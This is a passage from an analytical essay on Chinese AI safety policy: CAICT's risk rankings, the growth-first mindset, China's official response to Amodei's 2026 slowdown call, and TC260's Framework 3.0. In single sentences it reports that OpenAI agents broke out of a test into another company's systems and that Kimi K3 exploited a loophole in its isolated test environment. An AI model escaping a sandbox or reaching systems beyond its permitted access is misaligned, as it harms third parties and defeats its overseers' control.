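CAICT did not dismiss loss of control, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its method makes it very hard for an unprecedented catastrophe to rank highly. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year and does one unit of harm, while losing control of an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would do a million units. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives 1 for the leak and 100 for loss of control, so loss of control should rank first. CAICT must have assumed much smaller odds or given severity less weight than this. It also seems to count immaturity twice, because an immature technology is already unlikely to do harm soon.

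The report ranked loss of control low because its four writers judged the danger to be far off, not because they were uninformed. According to *ChinAI #343*, they came from CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry, and they cited recent foreign research on jailbreaks and model capabilities. Events since then have made their judgment less plausible. In February 2026 CAICT added loss of control and deception to its own benchmark, and in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. By CAICT's own criteria, loss of control should now rank higher.

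Another reason for the low priority is summed up in a saying common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an article on AI regulation, and Singer and Sheehan think it captures the mood after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the CAC had proposed that developers guarantee that all their models' training data and output were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which was effectively impossible. The economy was struggling, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June. Scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC adopted many of the suggestions in the final rules that July.

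The saying makes sense if the threat is a foreign rival with better technology, but not if the threat is the technology itself, because faster development would then make the country less secure.

The story also qualifies Geopolitechs' view that academic debate has had "limited influence" on policy. Scholars clearly influenced the 2023 rules, but they were asking for lighter regulation when officials badly wanted growth. Scholars who want heavier regulation have had much less success. Zhou Hui's safety valve is still only a proposal, and he admits that legal scholars do not agree that China needs a comprehensive AI law.

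Officials also have firm targets for spreading AI. The government's "AI+" programme calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A local official can win promotion by helping to meet such a target, but there is no similar target for safety.

All of this could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. The Singaporean news network CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In interviews collected in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan says that Americans treat every AI accident or breakthrough as a sign of how close AGI is. He thinks China's leaders look at new evidence without that preconception. They see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries.

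Chinese companies have their own reasons for putting safety off. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said their makers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too. This is an odd reason to accelerate, and his doubt about Chinese models may already be out of date. Thorbecke notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, according to the American company Frontier Security.

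Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories think they can piggyback on American alignment work. They can copy published methods, but they would still need to check that the methods worked on their own models. jacquesthibs has the impression that many Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A developer who expects AI to match people and then stop improving has little reason to fear losing control of it.

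### The attack on the American slowdown call

The response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 showed how quickly geopolitics could take over the subject. Two days after his essay appeared, the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said his real aim was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance. On the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

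The newspaper attacked the safety proposal on safety grounds, arguing that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It did not say that the danger was imaginary.

A longer article followed on September 18. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) conceded that there were legitimate safety concerns, but concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their lead. Its analysts gave somewhat different reasons:

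- Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers. He added that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could present slower growth as "responsible leadership".
- Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could afford more testing and audits, while newcomers would struggle.
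- Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw an attempt to preserve American technological dominance.

Liu's point is a standard objection to costly regulation, and it applies equally to the CAC's rules. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is not especially Chinese, since the newspaper quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, making the same accusation.

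Another article in the newspaper was less careful. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down AI and those who refused to were both trying to contain China. The experts attributed the same motive to opposite positions, so neither position is much evidence for it.

Chinese scholars had questioned Anthropic's timing before Amodei's essay. When Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&amp;D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. The timing proves little, because when a company spends most of a year preparing to sell shares, anything it announces in that period will fall close to the sale.

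Global Times also argued, fairly, that a company that really believed in slowing down would do so itself. Anthropic had not done so when the article appeared, but by the end of November it had reported delaying the training of its next model. Some Chinese institutions also have trouble meeting this standard. BAAI's chairman signed the 2023 pause letter, but his laboratory still does little safety research.

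Opinion outside the state media was milder. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describe it as scepticism rather than rejection: some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing development as one response. People who talk to American researchers are probably more open to the idea than most, but they had little to gain by saying this in private.

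Sheehan and Zhuang also compare Amodei's September essay with earlier appeals. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic's executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not comment. Amodei's essay added demands for tighter chip controls and warnings about the Chinese Communist Party, and officials mainly attacked those. This suggests that the essay's hostility to China provoked officials more than the idea of slowing down did. The comparison is imperfect, because the essay also got far more attention in the United States than the earlier appeals.

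### Sincere scientists and a strategic state

On September 14, 2026, TC260 published Framework 3.0, warning that AI's progress might exceed human control. The same day, the Foreign Ministry complained of fear-mongering. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the ministry was answering an American who wanted to cut off China's chip supply, while TC260 was advising Chinese developers about their own models.

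A government can use scientists without telling them what to believe, and the scientists can all be completely sincere. Yao, Zeng and Gao already disagree, so officials can send a worried scientist to a summit abroad and listen to a less worried one when they plan the economy. Scientists can use the government too. One who fears superintelligence will find it easier to get a safety institute approved by pointing out that Britain and the United States already have one.

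This arrangement favours some ideas over others. Officials have readily adopted the scientists' language about human control and their plans for monitoring and emergency response. Those plans also give the state more information and power. Officials have not required companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety or to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, both of which could slow development. Lee also finds little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone in the military wants restraint.

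Other governments can still reach agreements with a state like this if the agreements also serve its interests. According to jacquesthibs, Donald Trump said on November 20, 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's record of their meeting gave little detail. The two governments had already announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts it will be reliable in an emergency. When the Pentagon called on a crisis line about a spy balloon in 2023, Beijing declined the call.
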